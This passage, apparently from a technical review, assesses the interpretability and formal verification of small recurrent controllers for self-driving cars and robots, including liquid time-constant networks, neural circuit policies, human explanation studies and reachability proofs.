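An engineer who uses this method on a running robot has to infer the behaviour from the neuron alone. Wang and colleagues checked how often the inferred conditions actually held. In driving, the share ranged from 52% for the LSTM to 62% for the GRU, with the NCP at 60%. In the pendulum task, the NCP was best at 47%. An operator reading these explanations live would be misinformed about half the time, which is a more serious problem for a safety argument than an extra path.

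Each path must cover at least 10% of the recorded time steps, so a manoeuvre that takes up 1% of a drive, such as an emergency stop, shares a path with ordinary driving.

People also chose the world states. For driving, these were the car's speed, heading, position and heading error relative to the lane, and the curvature of the road. A neuron that stored information about the pedestrian behind the parked van would match none of these states, and its tree might not split at all.

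Even if the list included the pedestrian, each tree would still use only one time step, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a stop signal sets the brake latch to 1 and the latch stays at 1 long after the signal has gone. If the latch is at 1 in half of the time steps without a signal and at 0 in the rest, the tree puts both values on the same path. The variance on that path is 0.25, more than six times the highest average in the study. The score therefore treats memory as noise, though memory is the reason for using a recurrent network. Adding the time since the last stop signal to the world state would fix this example, but the engineer would need to know beforehand what the network remembers.

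The scores also don't account for the size of the network. The team scored a transformer with 128 neurons and got a variance of 0.007, a gap of 0.167 and a modularity of 0.981, all close to the small controllers' values, even though reading 128 sets of rules is more work than reading eight.

The trees were more convincing in a removal test. In the NCP that drives the car, three of the eight neurons appeared to do little for the task, judging by the rules. Two mainly followed speed, and the third had a tree that never split. Removing any one of these three left at least 97% of the distance free of crashes, while removing any one of the other five cut that share to between 3% and 29%. If the researchers named the three before running the test, they had a 1 in 56 chance of picking them by luck. This is only one network, but the rules led to a prediction that the test could have disproved.

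In HalfCheetah, one neuron's tree had a branch for touching down too early and another for flipping forwards. On the step after the early-touchdown branch became active, the robot's reward for forward motion was 5.4, compared with 6.2 otherwise. After the flipping branch became active, the reward was higher at first, as the body toppled forwards, but by the fourth step it had dropped to 5.0, compared with 6.7 otherwise. A neuron like this could warn of a fall.

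### Simple explanations and human accuracy

Wang and colleagues take their simplicity measures from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Lage, Chen and colleagues gave online workers rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, then asked them to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a changed input would alter the result. Of the 900 people recruited, the analysis included the 367 who passed the practice questions.

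Each new concept in the rules added about six seconds to people's response time, and each additional line added about one second. Longer rules also got worse ratings, but none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told people to put accuracy first, so people took longer over harder rules instead of making more mistakes. Those seconds hardly matter to an accident investigator who has weeks to spare. Questions about changed inputs, which are the closest to what a safety assessor asks, took longer than plain predictions and produced more errors.

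Wang and colleagues, who developed the tree method, also ran a study with ten people. Participants saw the car's camera image with a neuron's rules and chose between two steering angles. They were right 64.8% of the time with rules from the NCP and 60.3% with rules from other networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules help, because both figures are above the 50% expected from guessing. But nobody answered from the image alone, and most people can tell from a picture of a bend which way to steer, so the benefit of the rules is unknown.

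### Studies of people and controllers

Explanations can help people predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's path, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher with the paper's explanations than in the comparison conditions, one of which gave no explanation. Explanations written by human experts worked about as well as the paper's.

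People have done less well at diagnosing failures. *ACTER* (2024) showed 60 members of the public crashes in a simulated highway task. For each training crash, it told all of them which action was wrong, and it also told one of two groups what the car could have done instead. Both groups then had to diagnose new crashes.

| | With alternative actions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
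| Found a change that prevented the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The fuller explanations did not help, but the people who saw them rated them more useful and felt significantly more confident that they understood the car. That combination is dangerous in a safety review. It also makes it hard to rely on studies that only ask for opinions, such as *UniDrive* (2026), in which 25 licensed drivers picked the better of two explanations. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found a related effect among 232 people in a driving simulation, who rated the car's driving lower when its explanations contained mistakes, although the driving was identical.

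*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses the task closest to an engineer's work. Thirteen graduate students with some AI training had to find what made a simulated driver change its behaviour, in one case from normal driving to trying to hit other cars. The trigger was visible on the road, such as being in a certain lane next to a car. A trigger hidden in the driver's memory, such as an event ten seconds earlier, would probably be harder to find, because nothing on the road would show it when the behaviour changed.

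Another pitfall is asking people about the wrong system. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) replaces a game-playing network with a decision tree and asks participants to predict the tree's action, so their accuracy measures how well they read the tree. A separate fidelity score measures how often the tree and the network agree. For a controller that runs 50 times a second, though, 99% fidelity would still allow 30 disagreements a minute.

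A better test for the car that passes a parked van would use the real controller and whole drives. Engineers would watch several recordings, half of them accompanied by an explanation of what the hidden state stores, and then predict whether the car would brake if the van were twice as long. A simulator could supply the correct answers. If the engineers also stated their confidence, the test would show whether the explanation had improved their predictions or only made the engineers more certain.

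## How network design affects interpretability

Before training a controller, engineers can also make it easier to analyse through the design of its network. They choose the number of units, which units connect to each other and whether gates control the memory. They also choose between discrete and continuous time, and between a linear and a nonlinear state update.

### Number of units

An analyst can test every combination of units in a small network. Six units have 64 subsets, so the analyst could silence each subset in turn in a simulator. Nineteen units have 524,288 subsets, and 64 units have about $10^{19}$.

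The drawback of a small network is that it can store less, so one unit may serve several purposes. In the 12-unit networks that Hintze and colleagues studied, a single unit often carried information about more than one property.

A network with few units can still have many connection parameters. According to *On the Benefits of Biophysical Synapses* (2023), a fully connected network of 32 liquid units with 32 inputs can have 8,288 parameters.

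### Gates

An analyst can log the value of an LSTM's forget gate to see how fast a cell loses its content, without calculating a Jacobian. However, this value covers only the direct path from the cell to itself, so, like the single-cell tests, it misses memories that several cells store jointly.

Gates also add weights, giving an LSTM four sets instead of the one in a plain recurrent network. Albertini and Sontag's observability theorem does not apply to networks with gates.

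### Continuous time and the liquid equation

A discrete-time network calculates its next state, while a continuous-time network calculates how fast its state is changing, so the continuous-time network's time constants are in seconds. This is convenient for safety work because a time constant of one second stays the same when the update rate changes. A discrete unit that keeps 90% of its value at each step decays twice as fast if the update rate doubles.

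In the classic version, the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CT-RNN), each unit's time constant is fixed. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, let it vary:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\frac{h}{\tau} + f(h,x)\,(A-h)$$

Here $h$ is the state, $x$ the input, and $\tau$ and $A$ are constants that training sets. The function $f$ comes from the network's weights. *FLUID* (2026) collects the terms that contain $h$, although its printed version lacks the minus sign:

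$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+f\right)h + fA, \qquad \tau_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau f}$$

The effective time constant $\tau_{\text{eff}}$ equals $\tau$ when $f$ is zero and shrinks as $f$ grows.

Suppose $\tau$ is one second, $A$ is 1, and $f$ is 9 while a stop sign is in view and 0 otherwise. When the sign appears, the effective time constant drops from 1 to 0.1 seconds, and the unit moves towards 0.9, covering 90% of the distance in 0.23 seconds. When the sign leaves the picture, the unit takes 2.3 seconds to lose 90% of its value. The equation therefore shows directly that this unit responds ten times faster than it decays, which the rising-step test on LSTM cells would not have revealed.

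If $f$ is never negative, a state that starts between 0 and $A$ stays there, whereas an LSTM's cell state has no fixed limit. The time constant is a less reliable guide to how long a memory lasts, because $f$ can depend on the unit's own state. The doctoral thesis *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020) describes a neuron that has two stable values, near −70 and −20 millivolts, when it strongly excites itself, but only the lower one when its connection to itself is weak. In the units used above, if $f$ jumps from 0 to 4 when the state passes 0.5, the unit can hold the value 0.8 forever, although its effective time constant there is only 0.2 seconds.

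Liquid units are closely related to gated ones. Over a short time step $\Delta$, the update is approximately

$$h(t+\Delta) \approx \left[1-\Delta\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}+f\right)\right]h(t) + \Delta f A$$

The term in square brackets acts as an LSTM's forget gate does. The same $f$ also controls writing, but a unit can write only the constant $A$, whereas an LSTM cell can write content that depends on the input. This gives an analyst less to track but also limits the unit. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) ranks liquid networks as more expressive than CT-RNNs but less expressive than general learned differential equations. The original paper had claimed that liquid networks had superior expressivity within that wider family.

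Continuous time also adds computation, because a computer has to solve the equation numerically. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021) identify numerical solvers as the bottleneck and replace them with the approximate formula used in the CfC. This reduces the computation to the level of an LSTM, according to *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026).

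The solver also matters for safety, since the machine runs the solver's steps and not the equation. In the stop-sign example, the simplest solver with steps of 0.25 seconds would multiply the state's distance from 0.9 by −1.5 at each step, so the state would swing ever more widely even though the equation is stable. At 50 steps a second, the factor is 0.8 and the state settles at 0.9. An assessor therefore needs to analyse the solver's update at the step rate the machine uses.

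### Sparse wiring in four layers

A neural circuit policy (NCP) arranges liquid units in four layers, loosely modelled on the nervous system of a small worm. Sensory neurons receive the input and pass it to interneurons, which feed command neurons. The command neurons connect to one another in loops and drive the motor neurons. A common version has 12 interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron, 19 in all. The sensory neurons only hold the input features and are not counted.

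This wiring narrows down where a long memory can be. If interneurons do not feed each other and the motor neuron sends nothing back, the Jacobian has the form

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} D & 0 & 0 \\ P & C & 0 \\ 0 & Q & m \end{pmatrix}$$

where $D$ is diagonal and belongs to the interneurons, $C$ belongs to the command neurons and $m$ to the motor neuron. The eigenvalues of $J$ are the entries of $D$, the eigenvalues of $C$, and $m$. Any memory that depends on several neurons feeding each other must therefore be in $C$, a 6 × 6 matrix. In a fully connected network of 19 units, it could involve any of 361 recurrent connections.

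A wiring diagram alone does not show whether the network remembers anything. For example, the self-exciting neuron in Hasani's thesis has the same diagram whether it has two stable values or one.

For some of the networks in his thesis, Hasani went further and assigned roles to neurons before training. For a rover that parks itself, he used six command neurons, one for each movement in the manoeuvre. He chose connections that make one movement follow another, exclude another or persist, then used a random search to tune the connection strengths. Unlike ordinary hidden units, these neurons have labels from the start, but the labels still need checking because tuning can change what a neuron does. The method also requires a task that breaks down into known movements, which is true of parking but hardly true of driving through a town.

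*Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner and colleagues, 2018) had already claimed that such networks perform as well as deep ones and that their dynamics can be interpreted cell by cell. The best-known test of that idea took place in a car in 2020.

### Driving with 19 neurons

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a neural circuit policy (NCP) to keep a car in its lane. The NCP's 19 neurons turn 32 image features into a steering command through 253 connections. The researchers compared it with a feedforward convolutional network and with a fully connected LSTM and CT-RNN of 64 units each.

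In a trade-press report, Yuan (2020) wrote that the NCP's control network is 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN. These figures look ten times too large. A fully connected CT-RNN with 64 units and the same 32 features has 64 × 96 = 6,144 connections, 24 times as many as the NCP. An LSTM of that size has four times as many connections as the CT-RNN, or 97 times as many as the NCP.

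The study's passive test compared the networks' commands with a human's on recorded drives, and in its active test the networks steered a real car. The LSTM did best in the passive test but did not drive properly when the team added random noise to the camera image, with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the NCP is more robust than the much larger networks. The result also confirms that a low error on recorded drives is weak evidence of safe driving.

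The active test took place on a private track that was narrower than public roads and had no lane markings. No network trained on public roads drove it well, so the team trained the networks on recordings of a person driving the same track. They picked the trained weights by hand, balancing validation error against how well they expected each version to generalise. The road results therefore concern one track that the networks had been trained on, and picking the weights by hand leaves some room for bias.

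AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani saying that the networks focus on the kerbside and the horizon, and that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The team plotted each neuron's activity and time constant along the road. These plots show when a neuron is active and how fast it is reacting, but not how the car would steer without it. Wang and colleagues' removal test on an eight-neuron NCP is better evidence of what individual cells do.

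The controller also includes a separate convolutional front end, which turns each camera image into the 32 features that the 19 neurons receive. These features have no names, so any account of the neurons starts from unexplained inputs. If the front end fails to register a pedestrian, the neurons receive the same features as they would on an empty street, and studying the neurons will not reveal the mistake. However, the front end keeps nothing from one frame to the next, so the states of the 19 neurons hold the controller's entire memory. This makes the NCP unusually convenient for the hidden-state methods described earlier.

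### Chemical and electrical synapses

In the 2020 comparison, the NCP differed from the other recurrent networks in several ways at once, with fewer units, sparser wiring and a different kind of unit. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the wiring from that of the unit type.

They describe both kinds of unit as models of nerve cells. In an electrical synapse, neuron $j$ pulls neuron $i$ towards its own value $y_j$ with a constant strength. In a chemical synapse, it pulls neuron $i$ towards a fixed value $e_{ji}$, and the strength of the pull depends on $y_j$:

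$$\text{electrical: } g_{ji}(y_j - h_i) \qquad \text{chemical: } g_{ji}\,\sigma(a_{ji}y_j+b_{ji})\,(e_{ji}-h_i)$$

Electrical synapses lead to the CT-RNN because the factor that multiplies $h_i$ is constant. Chemical synapses make this factor vary, which leads to the liquid time-constant network (LTC). A chemical synapse also has four parameters, compared with one for an electrical synapse.

Farsang and colleagues trained five networks to imitate a human driver on summer and winter roads. The networks then steered for 125 runs per season in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded drives. Leaving the road counted as a crash. They also calculated the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the course of the road, and averaged it over the neurons. The table gives crash rates for the heavier of two levels of image noise, with a variance of 0.2.

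| Network | Units | Parameters | Correlation: summer, winter | Crashes: summer, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP wiring | 19 | 1,833 | 0.66, 0.64 | 11%, 1% |
| LTC, full wiring | 19 | 6,365 | 0.66, 0.70 | 18%, 2% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring | 19 | 482 | 0.65, 0.63 | 20%, 8% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring | 64 | 1,828 | 0.57, 0.52 | 5%, 3% |
| CT-RNN, full wiring | 64 | 8,320 | 0.40, 0.32 | 68%, 25% |

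The first four networks never crashed in runs with no noise or the lighter noise. The fully connected CT-RNN crashed in 2% of winter runs even without noise.

Wiring had a large effect on the CT-RNN. For the LTC, sparse wiring did not raise the correlation, and the gap between 11% and 18% in 125 runs could be due to chance.

Farsang and colleagues conclude that chemical synapses make driving more robust, but the result depends on how one matches the networks. When both networks had 19 neurons and NCP wiring, the LTC crashed less often than the CT-RNN but had almost four times as many parameters. A 64-unit CT-RNN with nearly the same number of parameters as the LTC crashed less often in summer and slightly more often in winter, but neither difference is statistically clear. *On the Benefits of Biophysical Synapses* also reports that CT-RNNs with $\tanh$ units learn about as fast and as accurately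 as LTCs.

Choosing a network by its correlation can also mean choosing one that looks more interpretable but drives worse. In the table, when the CT-RNN with NCP wiring grew from 19 to 64 units, its correlation fell, but so did its crash rate, from 20% to 5% in summer.

Smooth steering does not reliably indicate safe driving either. In summer conditions without noise, the fully connected CT-RNN tied for the smoothest driving, yet it was the only network that crashed under normal conditions.

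### Nineteen fully connected units

In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) asked whether the right kind of unit could make even a fully connected network interpretable. They gave every network 19 units and trained each type three times on the same lane-keeping task.

Their proposed unit, the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance unit (LRC), adds a second variable term, $\epsilon$:

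$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \epsilon\,\bigl[-\sigma(f)\,h + \tanh(u)\,e\bigr]$$

Here $f$ and $u$ depend on the input and the other units, and $e$ is a constant. The factor $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the input and the state. It changes how fast the unit moves but not the value it moves towards. When $\epsilon$ is near 0, the state barely changes, much as a GRU's does when its update gate is near 1. A simpler version, the LC, varies $\epsilon$ but keeps $f$ fixed. Both versions have a form with one activation function per neuron (NA) and a form with a separate function per synapse (SA).

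The main interpretability score is again a correlation averaged over 1-kilometre drives in summer and winter. The table's row labels are inferred by matching the correlations to models in the order in which the paper lists the models' losses. The minimal gated unit (MGU) is a GRU with its two gates merged into one.

| Model | Summer correlation | Winter correlation | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
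| LSTM | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.145 |
| GRU | 0.395 | 0.368 | 0.146 |
| MGU | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.145 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 | 0.315 | 0.218 |
| LTC | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.181 |
| LC-NA | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.173 |
| LC-SA | 0.462 | 0.533 | 0.163 |
| LRC-NA | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| LRC-SA | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.142 |

Farsang and Grosu write that the two LRCs have correlations more than 1.5 times those of the other models. Their results are inconsistent with this however the rows are labeled, because three models score between 0.645 and 0.666 in summer and only two of them can be LRCs. The third is almost certainly the LTC, since the fully connected LTC in the 2024 study scored 0.66 and 0.70.

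The variable time constant that the LTC and the LRC share seems to account for most of the difference in scores. The paper's abstract attributes the interpretability of dense networks to variable capacitance, $\epsilon$, but the LTC lacks this term and scores well above the LC, which has it. Variable capacitance may help in winter, but the scores of individual neurons vary widely (the standard deviations are 0.24 to 0.32), and there were only three training runs. The LRC has the lowest validation loss, slightly below the LSTM's and well below the LTC's. On a second loss that emphasises sharp bends, the LTC does as well as the other two.

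The new figures also include a fully connected CT-RNN with 19 units, which the 2024 comparison lacked. It scores 0.39 and 0.32, close to the earlier 64-unit version and far below the 19-unit CT-RNN with NCP wiring. Sparse wiring therefore appears to matter for the CT-RNN even when the number of units is the same.

Farsang and Grosu chose 19 units because adding units to the smaller models to match the LRC's parameter count made them less interpretable. They suggest that a small network has to learn more meaningful features per neuron. They give no figures for this, but the 2024 comparison of 19 and 64 units also suggests that smaller networks are more interpretable.

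### Whether correlation with steering explains anything

The 2026 scores compare each neuron with the network's own steering commands, which closely follow the road. The network calculates these commands from the same neurons, so some correlation is inevitable. In an NCP, one of the 19 neurons is the motor neuron that produces the command, so its score is about 1.

A network of 19 neurons that all copied the steering command would score a perfect 1, but nobody could learn from it which parts of the image or which earlier frames led to the command. A neuron that became active only when a pedestrian stepped into the road would score close to 0 on a drive without pedestrians, even if it were the most important neuron for safety. Neurons that repeat the current bend, which is already visible in the camera image, also score higher than neurons that store information the image does not show.

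As with probes, an engineer would still have to silence or change a neuron in closed loop to find out whether it influences the steering, and an untrained recurrent layer on the same front end would be a useful baseline.

In a network of 19 units, an assessor could still use the scores to set aside the neurons that just follow the steering. The remaining neurons are more likely to hold a memory of a pedestrian behind a parked van, so the assessor could examine those.

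### Saliency maps of the front end

Both studies by Farsang and her co-authors also produce saliency maps with VisualBackprop, which projects the deepest feature maps of a convolutional network back onto the image. In the 2024 study, the maps for NCP-wired networks concentrated on the road in summer and on its edges in winter, while those for fully connected networks also included irrelevant areas. In the 2026 study, the LSTM's maps included irrelevant areas in both seasons.

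These maps describe only the front end. The recurrent part affects them indirectly, because the two parts train together. If an engineer replaced every weight of the 19 neurons with a random number after training, the car would swerve off the road but the maps would not change. By the randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed, the maps therefore give no information about the recurrent part.

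To measure how robust the maps are to noise, the studies compare the map of a clean image with the map of the same image after adding noise. They score each pair of maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for entirely dissimilar ones. The LTC with NCP wiring kept its maps most similar in the 2024 results, and the LRCs did in the 2026 results, across 1,600 pairs of images per season.

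A stable map is desirable when the only change is noise, but a front end that produced the same map for every image would score a perfect 1. The test needs a counterpart in which the engineer adds a pedestrian to the image and checks that the map changes. Robustness may count as interpretability in this line of work because Hasani's 2020 thesis defines interpretability as checking for a list of desirable properties, including causality, fairness, robustness and trust. Under that definition, a controller can become more interpretable by becoming more robust, even if nobody understands it better.

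### Linear recurrence

In the simplest state-space model, the next state is a linear function of the old state and the input:

$$h(t+1) = M\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad h(T) = M^T h(0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M^{T-1-t} B\,x(t)$$

Several analyses that are approximate for an LSTM become exact here. Each past input's contribution to the state is one term in the sum, so the attribution methods that disagreed on three frames of driving can disagree only after the state passes through a nonlinear output. The eigenvalues of $M$ give the memory times everywhere in the state space, not just near a fixed point. Each constant input has exactly one fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue equals 1.

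For the same reason, such a model cannot be a latch. Mamba avoids this limit by letting the input set $M$ and $B$, so that the update is still linear in the state but can treat different inputs differently. If $\delta$ is the difference between two hidden states that receive the same inputs, then

$$\delta(t+1) = M(x(t))\,\delta(t)$$

The difference between two starting states fades at a rate that depends only on the inputs. An engineer could therefore take one recorded drive, multiply the matrices for its inputs, and calculate how much of any starting state would remain at the end. In a GRU, that amount also depends on the hidden state.

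A one-unit network of this kind can store a stop signal by setting $M$ to 0 when a signal arrives, writing a new value, and then keeping $M$ at 1. However, it also keeps errors, so if a disturbance shifts the stored value from 1 to 0.9, the value stays at 0.9, whereas the $\tanh$ latch pulls its state back. If $M$ is slightly below 1, the stored value gradually fades.

The exactness applies to only one layer at a time. Practical models stack several layers with nonlinear functions between them, so the state of one layer changes the matrices of the next and the joint update is nonlinear. Closing the control loop also makes the update nonlinear, even with one layer, because the state affects the action and the action affects the next input. The video-game tests by Li and colleagues show that trajectory methods work on Mamba, but they do not show whether Mamba is easier to understand than a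 GRU. The S6 cell's high rewards on humanoid robots do not show this either.

*Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) describes Liquid-S4, which builds liquid units into a state-space model. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, liquid-inspired models now reach 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody can plot the activity of every neuron along a road in a model that large, so engineers can't tell from the word "liquid" in a product description whether they can audit the product.

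### Connected research groups

Much of the evidence for liquid networks comes from people who developed them. Radu Grosu co-wrote the driving studies of 2020, 2024 and 2026. Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus co-wrote the first two, as well as the comparison by Wang and colleagues in which the NCP had the largest information gap. The 2024 and 2026 studies also use the same driving dataset and simulator, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

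Work on other tasks provides a partial check. *Towards Green AI-Native Networks* (2025) evaluates an NCP that estimates the energy use of mobile-phone base stations, and it warns that LTCs tend to overfit. It attributes the overfitting to their bounded outputs, but this is unconvincing because a bounded output does not make a network memorise its training data. Having four parameters per synapse is a likelier cause.

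An independent team could usefully run one more lane-keeping experiment. It would train a single front end, freeze it, and then train LSTMs, CT-RNNs, LTCs and state-space models on top of it, each many times and all with the same number of parameters. The saliency maps would then be identical, so any difference in driving would have to come from the recurrent part. Silencing units one at a time would show whether the neurons whose activity tracks the road are also the ones that keep the car on the road.

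## Proving bounds and monitoring in operation

A manufacturer can prove that a controller's hidden state stays within a certain region, even without knowing what any of its units stores. If every state in that region leads to a safe command, the proof covers input histories that nobody has recorded. An explanation doesn't provide this guarantee, because an engineer may know which unit stores information about a pedestrian behind a van and still have no bound on how far a strange sequence of images could push that unit. But a proof holds only under its assumptions about the starting state, the inputs and often the machine being controlled.

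### Reachable sets, stability and contraction

The reachable set $\mathcal{R}(t)$ contains every hidden state that the network can be in after $t$ steps. Given a set of starting states and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed inputs, it grows by the rule

$$\mathcal{R}(t+1) = \{F(h,x) : h \in \mathcal{R}(t),\; x \in \mathcal{X}\}$$

An invariant region is one that the state cannot leave. To prove that a region is invariant, an engineer only has to show that a single update takes every state inside it, with any allowed input, to another state inside it.

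Suppose a one-unit network updates its state by $h(t+1) = \tanh(w\,h(t) + x(t))$, with $w = 0.5$ and inputs of size at most 0.1. If the state is within 0.195 of zero, the sum inside the $\tanh$ is at most 0.1975 in size, and $\tanh(0.1975)$ is just under 0.195. A state that starts within 0.195 of zero therefore stays there.

For the latch, with $w = 1.5$, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.894. The region within that bound contains both latched states, at +0.859 and −0.859, so the bound can't establish whether the car is braking. Smaller regions can. If the latch starts between 0.801 and 0.894, inputs of this size cannot move it out of that range, and the same holds between −0.894 and −0.801. These two ranges prove that weak inputs never flip the latch. To choose them, the engineer had to know that the network has two latched states, which a search for fixed points can reveal.

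Input-to-state stability limits the state by a fading effect of the starting state plus a term that depends on the largest input so far:

$$\lVert h(t)\rVert \le \beta(\lVert h(0)\rVert, t) + \gamma(\max\lVert x\rVert)$$

Here $\beta$ falls to zero over time, while $\gamma$ is zero without input and increases with the size of the input. The unit with $w = 0.5$ satisfies $|h(t)| \le 0.5^t\,|h(0)| + 2\max|x|$, because $\tanh$ never increases the size of a number. The latch is not input-to-state stable, because it can stay at 0.859 with no input.

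Contraction is the condition in Li and colleagues' proof about loops, that each update shrinks the distance between any two hidden states that receive the same input:

$$\lVert F(h,x) - F(h',x)\rVert \le c\,\lVert h-h'\rVert, \qquad c < 1$$

With $w = 0.5$ the constant $c$ is 0.5, so less than 0.1% of any difference between two states remains after ten steps. Contraction applies to every pair of states, whereas eigenvalues at a fixed point describe only small displacements near it and the finite-time Lyapunov indicator describes only the simulated runs.

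A network can be input-to-state stable and still keep a memory for as long as an input lasts. For example, the unit $h(t+1) = \tanh((0.5+|x(t)|)\,h(t))$ loses its state when there is no input, but a steady input of 1 turns it into the latch. An assessor who wants proof that the effect of old events on the car fades should therefore ask for contraction, or for incremental input-to-state stability, which also allows the two copies to receive different inputs. Zhang and Xu cite earlier work that uses the incremental condition to design stable recurrent controllers. Since both conditions rule out permanent memories, a latch needs regional guarantees like the two ranges above.

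### Unrolling the network and bounding its units

For larger networks, software has to do the calculation. The most direct method, unrolling, copies the network once for each time step and feeds each copy's hidden state into the next. This produces a feedforward network, which existing tools can check. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* that unrolling $n$ memory units over $t$ steps adds $(t-1)n$ nodes. For a network with 16 memory units running at 50 steps a second, unrolling ten seconds would add 7,984 nodes. In the worst case, the checking time grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

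The tool then has to limit what each unit can output. A ReLU unit is linear if its input $z$ is always positive or always negative. If $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $\alpha$ and a positive number $\beta$, the tool can examine both cases separately, which is exact but can double the work for each such unit. Alternatively, it can replace the bent line with a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{\beta(z-\alpha)}{\beta-\alpha}$$

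The triangle needs only one case but includes outputs that the unit cannot produce. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0.

An LSTM is harder to verify because its gates multiply signals, so a verification tool has to bound curved surfaces such as $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool called Prover that encloses each surface between two planes. To find the lower plane, Prover samples 100 points on the surface and fits a plane closely beneath them. It then uses calculus to find the most this plane rises above the surface, and lowers it by that amount. Prover repeats the procedure with different samples to get five candidate planes, and tunes a mixture of them to the property being proved. In a small example, the tuned mixture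 proved that the correct answer scored at least 0.01 above its rival, whereas the best single planes could not rule out a score up to 0.11 below.

### How the error grows

Small overestimates at each step can grow in later steps. Suppose two linear units hold a fading oscillation, and each update rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. If both units start between −1 and 1, both are within 0.35 of zero after ten steps. A tool that stores a separate range for each unit must fit a new upright box around the rotated square of possible states at every step, so its ranges widen by a factor of 1.27 each time and reach ±11 after ten steps.

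Planes avoid this error because they preserve relationships between units, but they still lose some accuracy at every nonlinear function. Ryou and colleagues tested Prover on a 32-cell LSTM that reads an image of a handwritten digit in slices. They tried to prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.01 could not change the network's answer. Prover succeeded for 91% of images when the network read them in four slices, but for only 63% when it read them in seven. The number of cells mattered much less, since a 128-cell network with four slices reached 95%. Their largest network had four layers of 256 cells and recognised six human activities from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data.

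All of these networks are classifiers that run in open loop. At 50 steps a second, a controller takes seven steps in 0.14 seconds.

### Invariants that avoid unrolling

With an invariant, a tool can check one copy of the network instead of hundreds. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU unit that adds each input to its memory. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the memory starts at zero. They propose the invariant that the memory going into step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$. This holds at the first step, where the memory is zero. If it holds at step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1)+3 = 3t$, so it also holds at the next step. The output therefore cannot reach 16 within five steps.

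The tool RnnVerify adds time as an extra input to the network and searches for growth rates that it can prove. When several units feed one another, loosening one unit's bound can invalidate another's, so the tool has to find rates that all hold at once.

On a small network, RnnVerify checked 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks with one or two recurrent layers, two to eight memory units and horizons of 2 to 20 steps. It proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries, or 67%, and the rest were inconclusive. It proved fewer queries at longer horizons because its bounds kept rising while the units' real values mostly did not. The test was fairly easy, since each original input stayed constant over time.

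### Proofs for the closed loop

In March 2026, Zhang and Xu presented a method that includes the machine in the proof. They trained a 4-unit recurrent network to imitate two simulated carts with springs and dampers, and an 8-unit network to imitate the carts' controller. They then computed every state that the connected networks could reach from a range of starting positions and speeds, up to time step 5 (0.4 seconds after the start).

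By then, nine ReLU calculations could fall on either side of zero, so an exact analysis had to consider up to 512 combinations. The method lets the engineer choose how many calculations to keep exact. It ranks them by the area of their triangles and relaxes those with the smallest. Keeping only two exact gave larger sets that still contained every reachable state.

Zhang and Xu also worked backwards from a small unsafe region to find the starting states that lead into it. When a proof fails, engineers can use those states as test cases. However, the method cannot detect an error in the network that imitates the carts. It also assumes that both hidden states start at zero, as in a controller just switched on. For a car that has been driving for an hour, a proof would have to start from every hidden state the controller could have by then, or use an invariant.

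Some safety requirements have no time limit, such as always staying in a safe region. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) show that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind for recurrent agents in a closed loop. Their method can still settle some of them by finding invariants, which prove that a condition holds forever, or paths that return to an earlier joint state and can therefore repeat forever. Such a path could prove that a robot may circle endlessly without reaching its target. With a fixed time limit, the problem is always solvable in principle if the network and its environment are piecewise linear.

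### Hidden states that cannot occur

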